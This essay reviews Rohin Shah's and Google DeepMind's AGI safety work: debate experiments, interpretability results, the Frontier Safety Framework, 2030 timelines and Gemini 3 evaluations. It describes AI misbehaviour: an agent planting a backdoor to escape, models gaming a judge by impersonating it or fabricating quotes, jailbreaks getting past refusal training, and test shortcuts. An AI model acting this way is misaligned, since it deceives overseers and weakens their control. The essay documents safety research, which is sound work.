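# Rohin Shah and Google DeepMind's AGI safety strategy, 2024–2025: timelines, misuse and misalignment

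## Shah's team at Google DeepMind and its 2024 summary of work

Rohin Shah heads the artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. AGI here means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shah has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he led two publications that set out the company's thinking on the dangers of AGI. The first, a summary of his team's research, appeared on 20 August 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for specialists. The second, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is an April 2025 paper that has 30 authors and represents the company's position. Shah gave his personal opinions in a long conversation on 4 December 2025 with Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and stressed that they were his alone. The episode did not come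 out until 2 June 2026, according to the directory Play Podcasts.

AI safety researchers classify harm from AI partly by who intends it. Misuse means a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, for example by having a chatbot help with a weapon. Misalignment means the system itself knowingly, in a broad sense of the word, causes harm its developer did not want. An extreme case would be an AI agent that plants a security hole in its owner's code so that it can escape later. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Safety teams use them to judge how long they have to prepare.

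Wiblin's listeners most often asked whether the team has a hard veto over training or deploying a future AGI. Shah answered that its role is advisory, and that if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed with a recommendation, Pichai's decision would stand. Shah would take an objection to his manager, Anca Dragan, who began as head of safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. If Dragan agreed, she would recommend to those above her that the company not launch. Shah disliked the question because it treats the safety team as the company's adversary, while he sees his job as giving decision makers the right information. That may well be a healthier way to run a company, but it leaves the decision to people Shah can only persuade.

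### The team and its bets

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, describe their group as the company's main team for technical work on existential risk from AI. The copy on the team's Substack is dated October 2024. The AGI Alignment half of the group studies how to make systems pursue what their developers intend. The Frontier Safety half tests models for dangerous capabilities and works on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for these tests and the protections that should follow. Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team in 2024, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. Separate teams under Dragan handled safety training for the current Gemini models and the question of whose values a model should reflect.

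The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the date of the post, or about 90% in some twenty months, though from a small base. When a reader asked for the headcount, Shah replied in a comment that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one draws the boundaries, and that this excluded people working on present-day safety.

Shah and his co-authors list three "big bets" for the preceding year and a half. Amplified oversight uses AI systems to help people judge AI outputs that they could not judge unaided. Developers now train models largely on ratings of their answers, and raters who cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one will reward persuasion. The team says it aims for supervision as good as a human could provide if they understood every reason behind the system's output. Frontier safety work examines whether a model could cause a catastrophe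 in the first place. The team had by then run and reported dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the smaller, openly released Gemma 2. The third bet, mechanistic interpretability, is the attempt to read a model's internal computations, and it was meant to help with the other two.

Most of the interpretability effort went into sparse autoencoders. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item matches a concept a person would recognise. The team published two improved designs and then Gemma Scope, a free set of autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models.

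### Debate, and what became of it

The post is franker about failure than company research summaries usually are. It reports that one of the team's interpretability tools found fewer users than the team had hoped, and that a line of work on how networks learn had mostly not helped with safety. The best example is its account of debate, because debate was the centre of the amplified oversight bet.

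Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, because an honest debater can point to the step where a false argument fails, and the judge needs to check only that step. A mathematical result shows that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Shah and colleagues point out that real debaters are imperfect, so a dishonest one can break an easy problem into hard pieces that a perfect opponent could answer but a real one cannot. A later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, gives the honest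 debater a strategy that requires only limited computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, though the team says the honest debater's work is still too long for the purpose.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, including Shah, tested debate empirically in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using language models in place of the human judge. They took 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets and made about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides over three rounds, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On three of the datasets, the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge and quote passages from it, which a tool then verified. On the other six, the judge and debaters had the same information and differed at most in skill.

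Three results disappointed the team. First, when only the debaters could read the source text, there were theoretical reasons to expect judges to do about as well with a debate as with the text itself. They did significantly worse, although every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than by guessing without the text. Second, when everyone had the same information, weak judges gained little or nothing from debate. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than without (p = 0.037), the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could easily be chance (p = 0.1), and the weakest and strongest judges both did worse. Shah and colleagues write in the post that weak judges do not outperform in this setting, which is slightly harsher than the paper, but the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence because it is one of several comparisons. Third, stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy only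 a little. This is the most serious of the three results, because debate is meant to make oversight improve as the systems being overseen improve.

More encouragingly, the paper found that debate beat "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer assigned at random. The experimenters concede that this is a weak rival, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The results were more telling when the AI chose its own side. When it chose wrongly, judges caught the error much more often in a debate than in consultancy, though debate made them somewhat less accurate when it chose correctly.

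Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments looked good, so they blamed the judges. The paper gives this some support. It reviews 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, 11 of 12 failures came from the judge's own logical errors, and often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The evidence was less clear on questions about common misconceptions, where in 6 of 12 cases the question itself was ambiguous, a problem that a better judge would not have fixed.

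All of this work tested models that researchers had prompted to debate but not trained to win, although debate is intended as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), again including Shah, used debate in training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the verdicts of a weaker, fixed model as the reward. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, a failure known as reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic trained to attack each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two.

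The gain of two percentage points is modest. The larger benefit is that accuracy did not decline afterwards, which matters because on tasks without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training. The critic could still exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every exchange through length alone, so the experimenters capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. They expect players to exploit the judge by default unless someone restricts them. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic began fabricating quotations. The experiment also covers only mathematics, where right and wrong are unusually clear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a paper from outside the company, is also relevant to the earlier results, because if the finding in its title holds generally, weak models were poor stand-ins for human judges.

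Sparse autoencoders fared worse. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Shah, tested whether the method could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by tricks absent from the training data. A linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers that can be fitted to a model's internal numbers, was almost perfect. Classifiers built on about 20 dictionary items could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new disguises, and further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers acknowledged that one task was not conclusive, but other groups had found similar results on other tasks. Within about a year of the 2024 post, the team had largely withdrawn from fundamental research on autoencoders, the main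 line of one of its three bets, and made it a lower priority. It kept autoencoders as a tool because they were still useful for work such as finding flaws in the experiment's own dataset.

### The dispute over commitments

The Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could pose severe risk without added protections. Critics noted that the framework does not bind Google to anything, and Shah and his colleagues agree. They write that the science is young, that best practice will have to change, and that what matters is "whether the work is actually done". They point to their tests of Gemini 1.5, which they consider sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

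One reader of the post was alarmed that the framework committed the company only to drawing up a response plan once a model reached a warning threshold, and called that a baseline of zero. The reader argued that if the science is too young for promises, that is a better reason not to build AGI than to build it without them. The reader also has a point about the evidence, because tests on a model that turned out to be harmless show that the team does its testing, but not what the company would do if a later model failed when stopping would be expensive.

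By December 2025 Shah had a stronger argument, which no longer depended on the science being young. He told Wiblin that good practice changes too fast for fixed promises. Two or three years earlier, many researchers had wanted to add alignment research to models' training data so that AI could help with that research. The prevailing opinion now is that developers should filter it out, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to include it would be committed to an outdated practice. But Shah's main objection was that companies back out of such promises. His example was Anthropic, whose first Responsible Scaling Policy used the word "commit" freely and whose later versions softened that language. He said he finds Google's words easier to trust because the company is so wary of promising anything.

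Shah's claim has held up well as a prediction about companies. Before the interview came out, Anthropic released a third version of its policy, and Wiblin added a note saying that it mostly dropped the term "commitment", for reasons related to Shah's. The original wording was still useful, because outsiders could compare it with the new text and see Anthropic retreat, and the company had to give its reasons. If Anthropic had promised nothing, it could have changed its practice in the same way without owing anyone an explanation. Similarly, if Google's statements are trustworthy because they promise so little, they also give the public little to hold it to.

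Shah's alternative is outside auditors with real access to a company, who would publish their findings with the sensitive parts removed. He argues that clever people can work around a rule written in advance because it is too crude, whereas an expert who studies the details can adapt. When Wiblin compared this to central banks' supervision of commercial banks, Shah called it almost exactly the model he would want.

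Auditors would need access to the companies, and Wiblin asked whether companies could at least commit to granting it. Shah thought this better than most commitments, but he worried that material from weapons-related tests could leak from evaluators with weaker security than Google's, and he repeated that such a promise would not be binding. So, on his account, auditors without legal powers would depend on the goodwill of the company they audit. He was also unsure that the political climate allowed for auditors. His fallback was AI Lab Watch, a scorecard based on companies' published documents. Zach Stein-Perlman compiles it alone, perhaps half-time. Shah admires its attention to detail but is not yet sure that it does any good.

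A scorecard like this also needs detailed documents, which makes Shah's position on safety reports awkward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had complained that Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro left out results needed to check its conclusions. Shah replied that the report exists mainly to record a formal decision that the model is safe, and that the details belong in research papers, which take longer. That is reasonable for people inside the company, but outsiders have to accept the decision first and check it later, if at all. His best answer is government institutes, since those in Britain and the United States already see more of the companies than the public does. But they work through partnerships with the companies, and he did not claim that they could stop a launch.

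### A plan under revision

The 2024 post does not estimate when AGI might arrive. The team says that its three bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". It explains that even perfect oversight during training would not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, because a system in unfamiliar situations may act in ways its overseers would never have approved. The team lists adversarial training (deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave), better estimates of a model's uncertainty, and monitoring as further work. It also says it is revising its whole approach, beginning with a map of the ways misalignment could arise. The April 2025 paper, published about eight months later, treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible.

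## Why the 2025 paper plans for powerful AI by 2030

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI will arrive, but they find it plausible that developers will build it by 2030. They attach no probability to that date and do not call it the most likely one. It is a planning assumption, which is weaker than a median forecast (the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not). In the company's blog post on the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) were less specific, writing that AGI "could be here within the coming years".

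The blog post and the paper also refer to different levels of capability. The blog post uses AGI in the usual sense, while the paper's reference level is Exceptional AGI, which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The term comes from a scale in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) that runs from Emerging through Competent, Expert and Exceptional to Superhuman. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose would be compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. An Exceptional AGI would therefore outperform about 99% of practitioners in most fields of mental work, though it could be poor at a few. Competent AGI, set at the 50th percentile, is closer to what most people have meant by AGI.

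It may be hard to tell when a system has reached this level. Morris and colleagues say that classifying systems clearly will require a standard set of test tasks, which did not exist when they wrote. Google researchers were still working towards one in 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published that year, starts from a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. People could well disagree in 2030 about whether any system has reached the level the 2025 paper plans for.

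### Five assumptions and an anytime plan

The 2030 date is one of five assumptions that shape the plan. Shah and colleagues first assume that developers will keep building AI as they do now, by applying more computation and data to learning and search, with better algorithms to use both efficiently. This lets them design protections for systems trained much like today's. If progress under this paradigm stalls, much of their research will lose its relevance, but most of the danger will also go away. If another paradigm replaces it, they would have to rethink their safety plan from the start. They think this is unlikely, because money, hardware and trained staff are committed to the current paradigm and they know of no alternative that is close to competing with it.

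Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will keep improving after it matches the best humans. They found no principled reason why progress in general should stop at the human level. Chess programs passed that level long ago. The best program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, which gives it an expected score of 98.8% against the strongest human player in history. This assumption is why the plan depends on amplified oversight. Eventually, they expect AI to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires.

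The third assumption is that timelines are uncertain, so the paper takes what it calls an anytime approach. It plans measures that a developer could quickly add to its existing training and deployment process whenever they became necessary. This rules out research that might take many years to produce results. The paper's examples are agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), the science of how deep learning works, and formal methods, which aim to prove that a program behaves as intended. Shah and colleagues accept that such work could make AI safer than anything in their plan, but they leave it out because it might not be ready in time. They use methods that are more ad hoc but available sooner.

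The remaining assumptions are that AI research could accelerate sharply once AI does it, but that capability will grow without large jumps relative to what developers put in. Because research could accelerate, safety research must speed up too, with AI's help. The team can prepare for the next few generations of models and leave superintelligence for later because it expects no large jumps.

### The evidence from computing power

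Shah and colleagues chose 2030 partly because they can make informed estimates of the inputs to AI only about five years ahead. They expect the current paradigm to last beyond that period.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grew about fourfold a year for the largest models between 2010 and 2024. Mobile phone adoption, by comparison, doubled each year at its peak. To judge whether the trend could last, Shah and colleagues relied on *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The study examined four possible limits: electric power, the supply of chips, the supply of training data, and the minimum time that data needs to pass through a large network. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's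 model of March 2023. Epoch AI expects power to run short first and chips next. Reaching that scale would also require hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues think developers might spend that much, because wages make up more than half of the world economy and automation could capture some of that value.

Better algorithms add to the growth in computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to bring a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over five years, fourfold annual growth in compute comes to 4^5, or about 1,000. The same five years contain 7.5 periods of eight months, so efficiency would improve by a factor of 2^7.5, or about 180. Multiplying the two gives roughly 180,000. To match the largest run of 2030, a developer using 2025 methods would need some 180,000 times as many operations as the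 largest run of 2025. (The figure of 10,000 for compute alone is higher than 1,000 because it counts from GPT-4, and so covers nearly seven years.)

This is a very large number, but it measures only the inputs to AI. Nobody knows how much effective compute an Exceptional AGI would need, and the paper does not estimate it. Shah and colleagues claim only "reasonable support" for the view that more compute, data and algorithms will keep producing meaningful gains. They are more confident that these inputs drove past progress.

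The efficiency factor is the least certain part of the calculation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later study that Shah co-authored, put the gain at about 6 times a year, whereas a halving every eight months amounts to 2.8. At 6 times a year, the five-year factor would be about 7,800 instead of 180. But the study's estimates ranged from no gain to 50 times a year, so both figures are very uncertain.

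The 2030 training run is also in some doubt. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that, with present technology, moving data between and within chips makes three-month runs inefficient above 2 × 10^28 operations, a tenth of the projected size. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still found that growth in compute, investment, data and energy could probably continue until 2030. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

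More recent figures are mixed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in late 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months, or about 3.3 times a year. Both rates are below fourfold a year. A few leading companies can still grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year, which can continue for some years but not indefinitely.

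### What the forecasts support

Most of the forecasts the paper cites have medians well after 2030. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the computation needed to train AI with estimates for the human brain, and got a median of 2052 for AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040. Tom Davidson built on that work with a model of rising research spending and got 2043. Surveys have asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

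A forecast with a late median can still leave a substantial chance of early arrival. Cotra's 2022 update, which gave a 15% chance by 2030, is the most direct support for the paper's assumption. Shah and colleagues give more prominence to weaker evidence: as of October 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus thought it 80% likely that an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. In this test, three judges each hold two-hour conversations with the AI and with three humans, and the AI passes if at least two judges take it for a human. That is a much lower bar than outperforming 99% of skilled adults in most kinds of mental work. The surveys, by contrast, concern machines that beat human workers on both quality and price at every task. This is well beyond Exceptional AGI, so the survey medians probably overstate the wait.

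The forecasts support calling powerful AI by 2030 "plausible" if that means about a one-in-seven chance. They don't support "likely", which the paper does not claim. Shah and colleagues also doubt that anyone can forecast this well. They cite a review of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015, in which the experts' predictions contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of laypeople. Another reason for doubt is that the median forecast in a survey moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

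A chance of this size can be enough to justify the plan. If the probability is 15% and preparation would prevent the harm, preparing is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 15% of the loss. A catastrophe for humanity would be so large a loss that preparation could easily meet this condition. With ordinary risks, a company can wait until something goes wrong and then fix it, but here the first accident might be too large to recover from. Preparing early also wastes little if powerful AI arrives late, because anytime measures work on the models that companies already have.

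However, the same argument gives less support for leaving out slower research. If powerful AI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, there is an 85% chance of more time, in which case research that takes ten years might be very valuable. Shah and colleagues partly concede this by calling their focus suitable for an AI company's main safety programme and saying that slower research also deserves investment, but they do not say how much or from whom. The question is more pressing because Shah himself told 80,000 Hours that AI barely on par with human AI researchers might be a decade away.

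### How research could accelerate itself

The five-year sum assumes a steady pace. If AI systems could do AI research, they might produce better AI systems, which would do the research faster still, and the result could be an intelligence explosion. Economists disagree about whether anything like this will happen. William Nordhaus concluded that growth rates of 20% a year are at least a century away, while other growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace human labour. Shah and colleagues examine the question with an equation based on work by the economist Charles Jones:

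(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it. The left side is the growth rate of A. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much additional effort helps, and θ sets the overall speed. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so I = cA. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by A gives:

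dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, with γ = λ − β + 1

Growth accelerates if γ is greater than 1, which is equivalent to the returns to research, r = λ/β, being greater than 1. Each doubling of efficiency then supplies enough extra research effort to make the next doubling come sooner. If r is below 1, the additional researchers can't compensate for how much harder new ideas become to find.

In a simple case, β = θ = c = 1 and A starts at 1. The equation then reduces to dA/dt = A^r, and the initial growth rate is 100% per unit of time.

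| Returns to research | A at time 2 | A at time 4 | A at time 5 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.83 | 5.6 | 21 | 37 | falls to 54% by time 5 |
| r = 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 148 | stays at 100% |
| r = 1.2 | 12.9 | 3,125 | infinite | reaches 500% by time 4 |

With r = 0.83, software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage in each period. With r = 1.2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which becomes infinite at time 5. No real quantity does that, so the model must stop applying before then.

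The value 0.83 comes from computer chess, the field with the best data. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is only a little more than one standard error away. They also consider the chess evidence weak, because progress may attract research effort as well as result from it, and they could not correct for this. Their 90% intervals for other fields are wide: 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning, 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, and 1.28 to 6.90 for SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Shah and colleagues write that none of these fields has returns significantly above 1, but the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. They reasonably conclude that the evidence does not rule out runaway growth. A value of 1.2 is plausible,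 since *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25.

If the returns to research, r, are above 1, growth accelerates without limit, but the explosion need not be sudden. *GATE* uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, and has software efficiency initially growing at 70% a year. With those numbers, the equation above reaches infinity after about 18 years.

Shah and colleagues point out two simplifications. Thinking is the equation's only input to software progress, but real AI research also needs experiments, which can use a lot of computing power. This omission leads the model to overestimate growth. The model also holds the stock of computers fixed, although companies would surely keep buying more, and this leads it to underestimate growth. They don't try to work out which effect is larger.

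### Smooth in inputs, not in time

An intelligence explosion is consistent with the fifth assumption, approximate continuity, because continuity concerns capability relative to inputs such as compute, data and research effort, and places no limit on the pace in calendar time. Automated researchers would speed up progress by adding research effort. In the example with r = 1.2, software becomes 32 times more efficient by time 2.5, another 32 times by time 3.75, and another 32 times by time 4.375, with each step taking half as long as the one before. Progress would look smooth when plotted against research effort, but people would have less and less time to react. This is why the paper relies on AI to accelerate safety work as well.

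Continuity matters because it lets the team test its methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the stakes rise. If a model of any ability could appear at any time, adequate protection would be impractical. Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises, but not ones that are too large, too frequent or too general. A model should not go from useless to reliable at a task in one step, because the disasters they worry about depend on carrying out complex plans reliably. Surprises should be rare enough for emergency efforts to handle. A leap in one narrow skill is less dangerous than a leap in all skills at once, because the model's other weaknesses would still limit it.

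Their case is partly historical. When thousands of people work on improving something, they divide the problem into many parts, so a breakthrough in one part seldom improves the whole very much. Katja Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology for sudden leaps and found several, but judged them to be rare.

The rest comes from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. One study the paper cites extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute and predicted average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points. Another used a twentieth of the compute of the model whose results it predicted, and its prediction of the average error on 17 tasks was within one point. An error of 20 points is large, because a forecast of 50% correct would be compatible with anything from 30% to 70%. At fourfold annual growth in compute, a tenfold increase takes only about 20 months.

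Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Sometimes it hardly changes as models grow and then rises abruptly, which researchers call emergence. Shah and colleagues found that most of these jumps were below 50 percentage points, and that very few took a model from chance to above 90%. They cite GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to trip up language models. Each jump followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in compute, so intermediate models might have shown a gradual rise. Other researchers had argued that many jumps disappear with a different measure, such as one that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. Shah and colleagues rightly do not rely much on this argument, because what matters in practice is often whether the model gets the task right, and people tend to find the smoother measure only after the jump.

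Ho and colleagues later produced better evidence on the general trend. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, as one would expect if progress is continuous. Frontier progress over time appeared to speed up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, shortly before models trained to reason at length arrived. But the speed-up is uncertain, because the method also produced false positives in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration.

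The paper adds that these trends do not address improvements in how people prompt a model or in the tools they connect to it. Most studies of emergence vary only the model's size, but such improvements can also raise capability at little cost. If someone outside the company discovered one for a model already in public use, many users could at once gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

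## Why the paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, intends harm, because that largely determines which protections could work. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which might confidently give answers that it knows are wrong but that pass its overseers' checks. The other two categories, mistakes and structural risks, have no adversary. An AI agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems acting together, with no single one at fault. For example, people might gradually hand political and economic decisions to AI until humanity loses control of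 them.

Misuse and misalignment can overlap. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help steal a copy of itself. In such a case, Shah and colleagues would combine the protections against both.

The paper distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what an AI system "knows", a term it defines very broadly. A system knows the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. A loan-approval model that has absorbed a bias against a minority is therefore misaligned. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system and its training.

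### What the paper leaves out

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they consider them much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. Ordinary safety engineering has made catastrophes from human error extremely rare, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. Developers can keep AI out of decisions with extreme stakes, such as the use of nuclear weapons, check its actions before they take effect, and release it in stages. More capable systems should also make fewer mistakes.

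They admit two exceptions. Competition could push armies to deploy AI despite the risks, and an AI scientist could invent something terrible without realising it. The second exception fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which plans for systems that outperform nearly all human experts and expects them to do a lot of research. More capable systems may avoid many small errors but also work in fields where a single error could be enormous.

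Structural risks are out of scope for a different reason. Shah and colleagues call them "a much bigger category", but each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a company cannot create alone. The focus on misuse and misalignment therefore reflects what an AI developer can do, not a ranking of dangers. It leaves out gradual loss of control, described in work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that the paper cites, which could leave people as powerless as a hostile AI would, even if every system involved did what its owner wanted. Shah and colleagues respond that no single technical solution is likely, but that better alignment would at least help society carry out whatever solutions it chooses. For instance, regulators could require models to follow rules too loosely worded to write as code.

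They also concede that technical work is half of what is needed and that governance is "equally if not more important". If one developer protects its model and another does not, an attacker can use the second. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the abilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors the company may consider before a release. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few protections, Google's release probably adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single launch, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

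Shah's remarks to 80,000 Hours make the omission look more serious. He expects AI that speeds up AI research to speed up alignment research too, because the two are so similar. Governance takes different skills, and he doubts that most governments will want to use AI for it. Speeding up governance is one of two jobs he would consider if he had to change careers, though he said he did not know how to do it.

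### From threat model to red team

Society prevents most deliberate catastrophes by making them hard to carry out and unattractive to attempt. Shah and colleagues worry that AI could weaken both safeguards, since it could give one person expert knowledge, help that person avoid detection and replace the accomplices an attack would otherwise need. They plan to keep people who would attempt such attacks from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities.

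The analysis begins with a threat model, a realistic account of who might cause harm and how. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. The company divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final action, and asked specialists what each phase had cost. It then estimated how much of the work AI could foreseeably automate. A model reaches the critical capability level for cyber when it helps with such attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

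Testers can't directly measure how much a model could help an attacker without carrying out a real attack, so they give it proxy tasks. They have to help the model perform as well as it can, as a determined attacker would. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised results on a cyber benchmark by up to 20 times. Testers also set an alert threshold below the critical level, to leave time to prepare protections.

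Once a model is dangerous, the simplest protection is to train it to refuse harmful requests, but this training is fragile. Much of its effect seems to come from changing the first few words of a response, and users keep finding prompts that get around it. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers in a decade on the same problem in image recognition, and it remains largely unsolved. Shah and colleagues therefore add further protections. Developers can monitor use and restrict risky abilities to vetted users, much as banks check their customers. They must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove the other protections. AI can also help defenders. Google DeepMind (2026) has since built 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds software vulnerabilities.

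Finally, a red team attacks the protections. It starts from a safety case, the written argument that the protections are sufficient, and tries to disprove one of its assumptions, such as that a classifier will notice questions about formulating a biological weapon. Because real attackers may work harder, the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to turn the results into a measure of overall risk, so experts still have to judge whether a model is safe to release.

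### The dispute over Gemini 3

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Each challenge tests one skill, such as writing an attack on a known flaw, and counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 10 to 200 attempts. This result put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed. But Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level, because it completed none of 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks in several stages.

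Zvi Mowshowitz raised two objections to this in *Gemini 3*. On two of the 11 challenges it solved, the model had found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. He called this hacking the test and thought it more troubling than the report recognised. He also distrusted a pattern in which a model passes the old test and the company then relies on a new one without showing it. He believed that the model probably gives attackers substantial help and that Google was downplaying this, but he did not think Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem.

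Shah told 80,000 Hours that he would not call the shortcuts hacking, because the model had found an easier route through a complicated environment rather than tampering with the test. He said he would have taken the same route without thinking of it as cheating. Google's experts judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges as intended, so they counted them. That decision seems right, since it made the model look more dangerous.

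Shah said the new test was robust enough to rule out the critical level but still under construction. He said that if Google published the details, it would have to explain every change in its next report and why the old results were no longer comparable. He also conceded that the report had given no quantitative results for this test, although it does give a score of 0 out of 13.

If the testers made at least ten attempts at each new challenge, as they did on the benchmark generally, the score of zero means the model failed at least 130 times. A model that succeeded on 2.3% of attempts would have had about a 95% chance of solving at least one challenge, if success was equally likely each time. However, the score does not show whether the model failed at the first stage of an attack or the last. Shah and colleagues recommend tests with milestones, so that developers can see gradual progress.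 The published scores are near the maximum on one test and still zero on another, so outsiders have little idea how close the critical level is.

Mowshowitz was also suspicious of how Google DeepMind assessed the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and at first the company could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. The company then revised its framework to focus more directly on real-world harm. Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, though it did better than Deep Think on some biology questions. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the company had improved its threat models and tests, but conceded that this is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts. He may well be right about the reason, but someone outside the company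 needs to confirm that the new rules are better, because it changed them just as its models were approaching the old limits.

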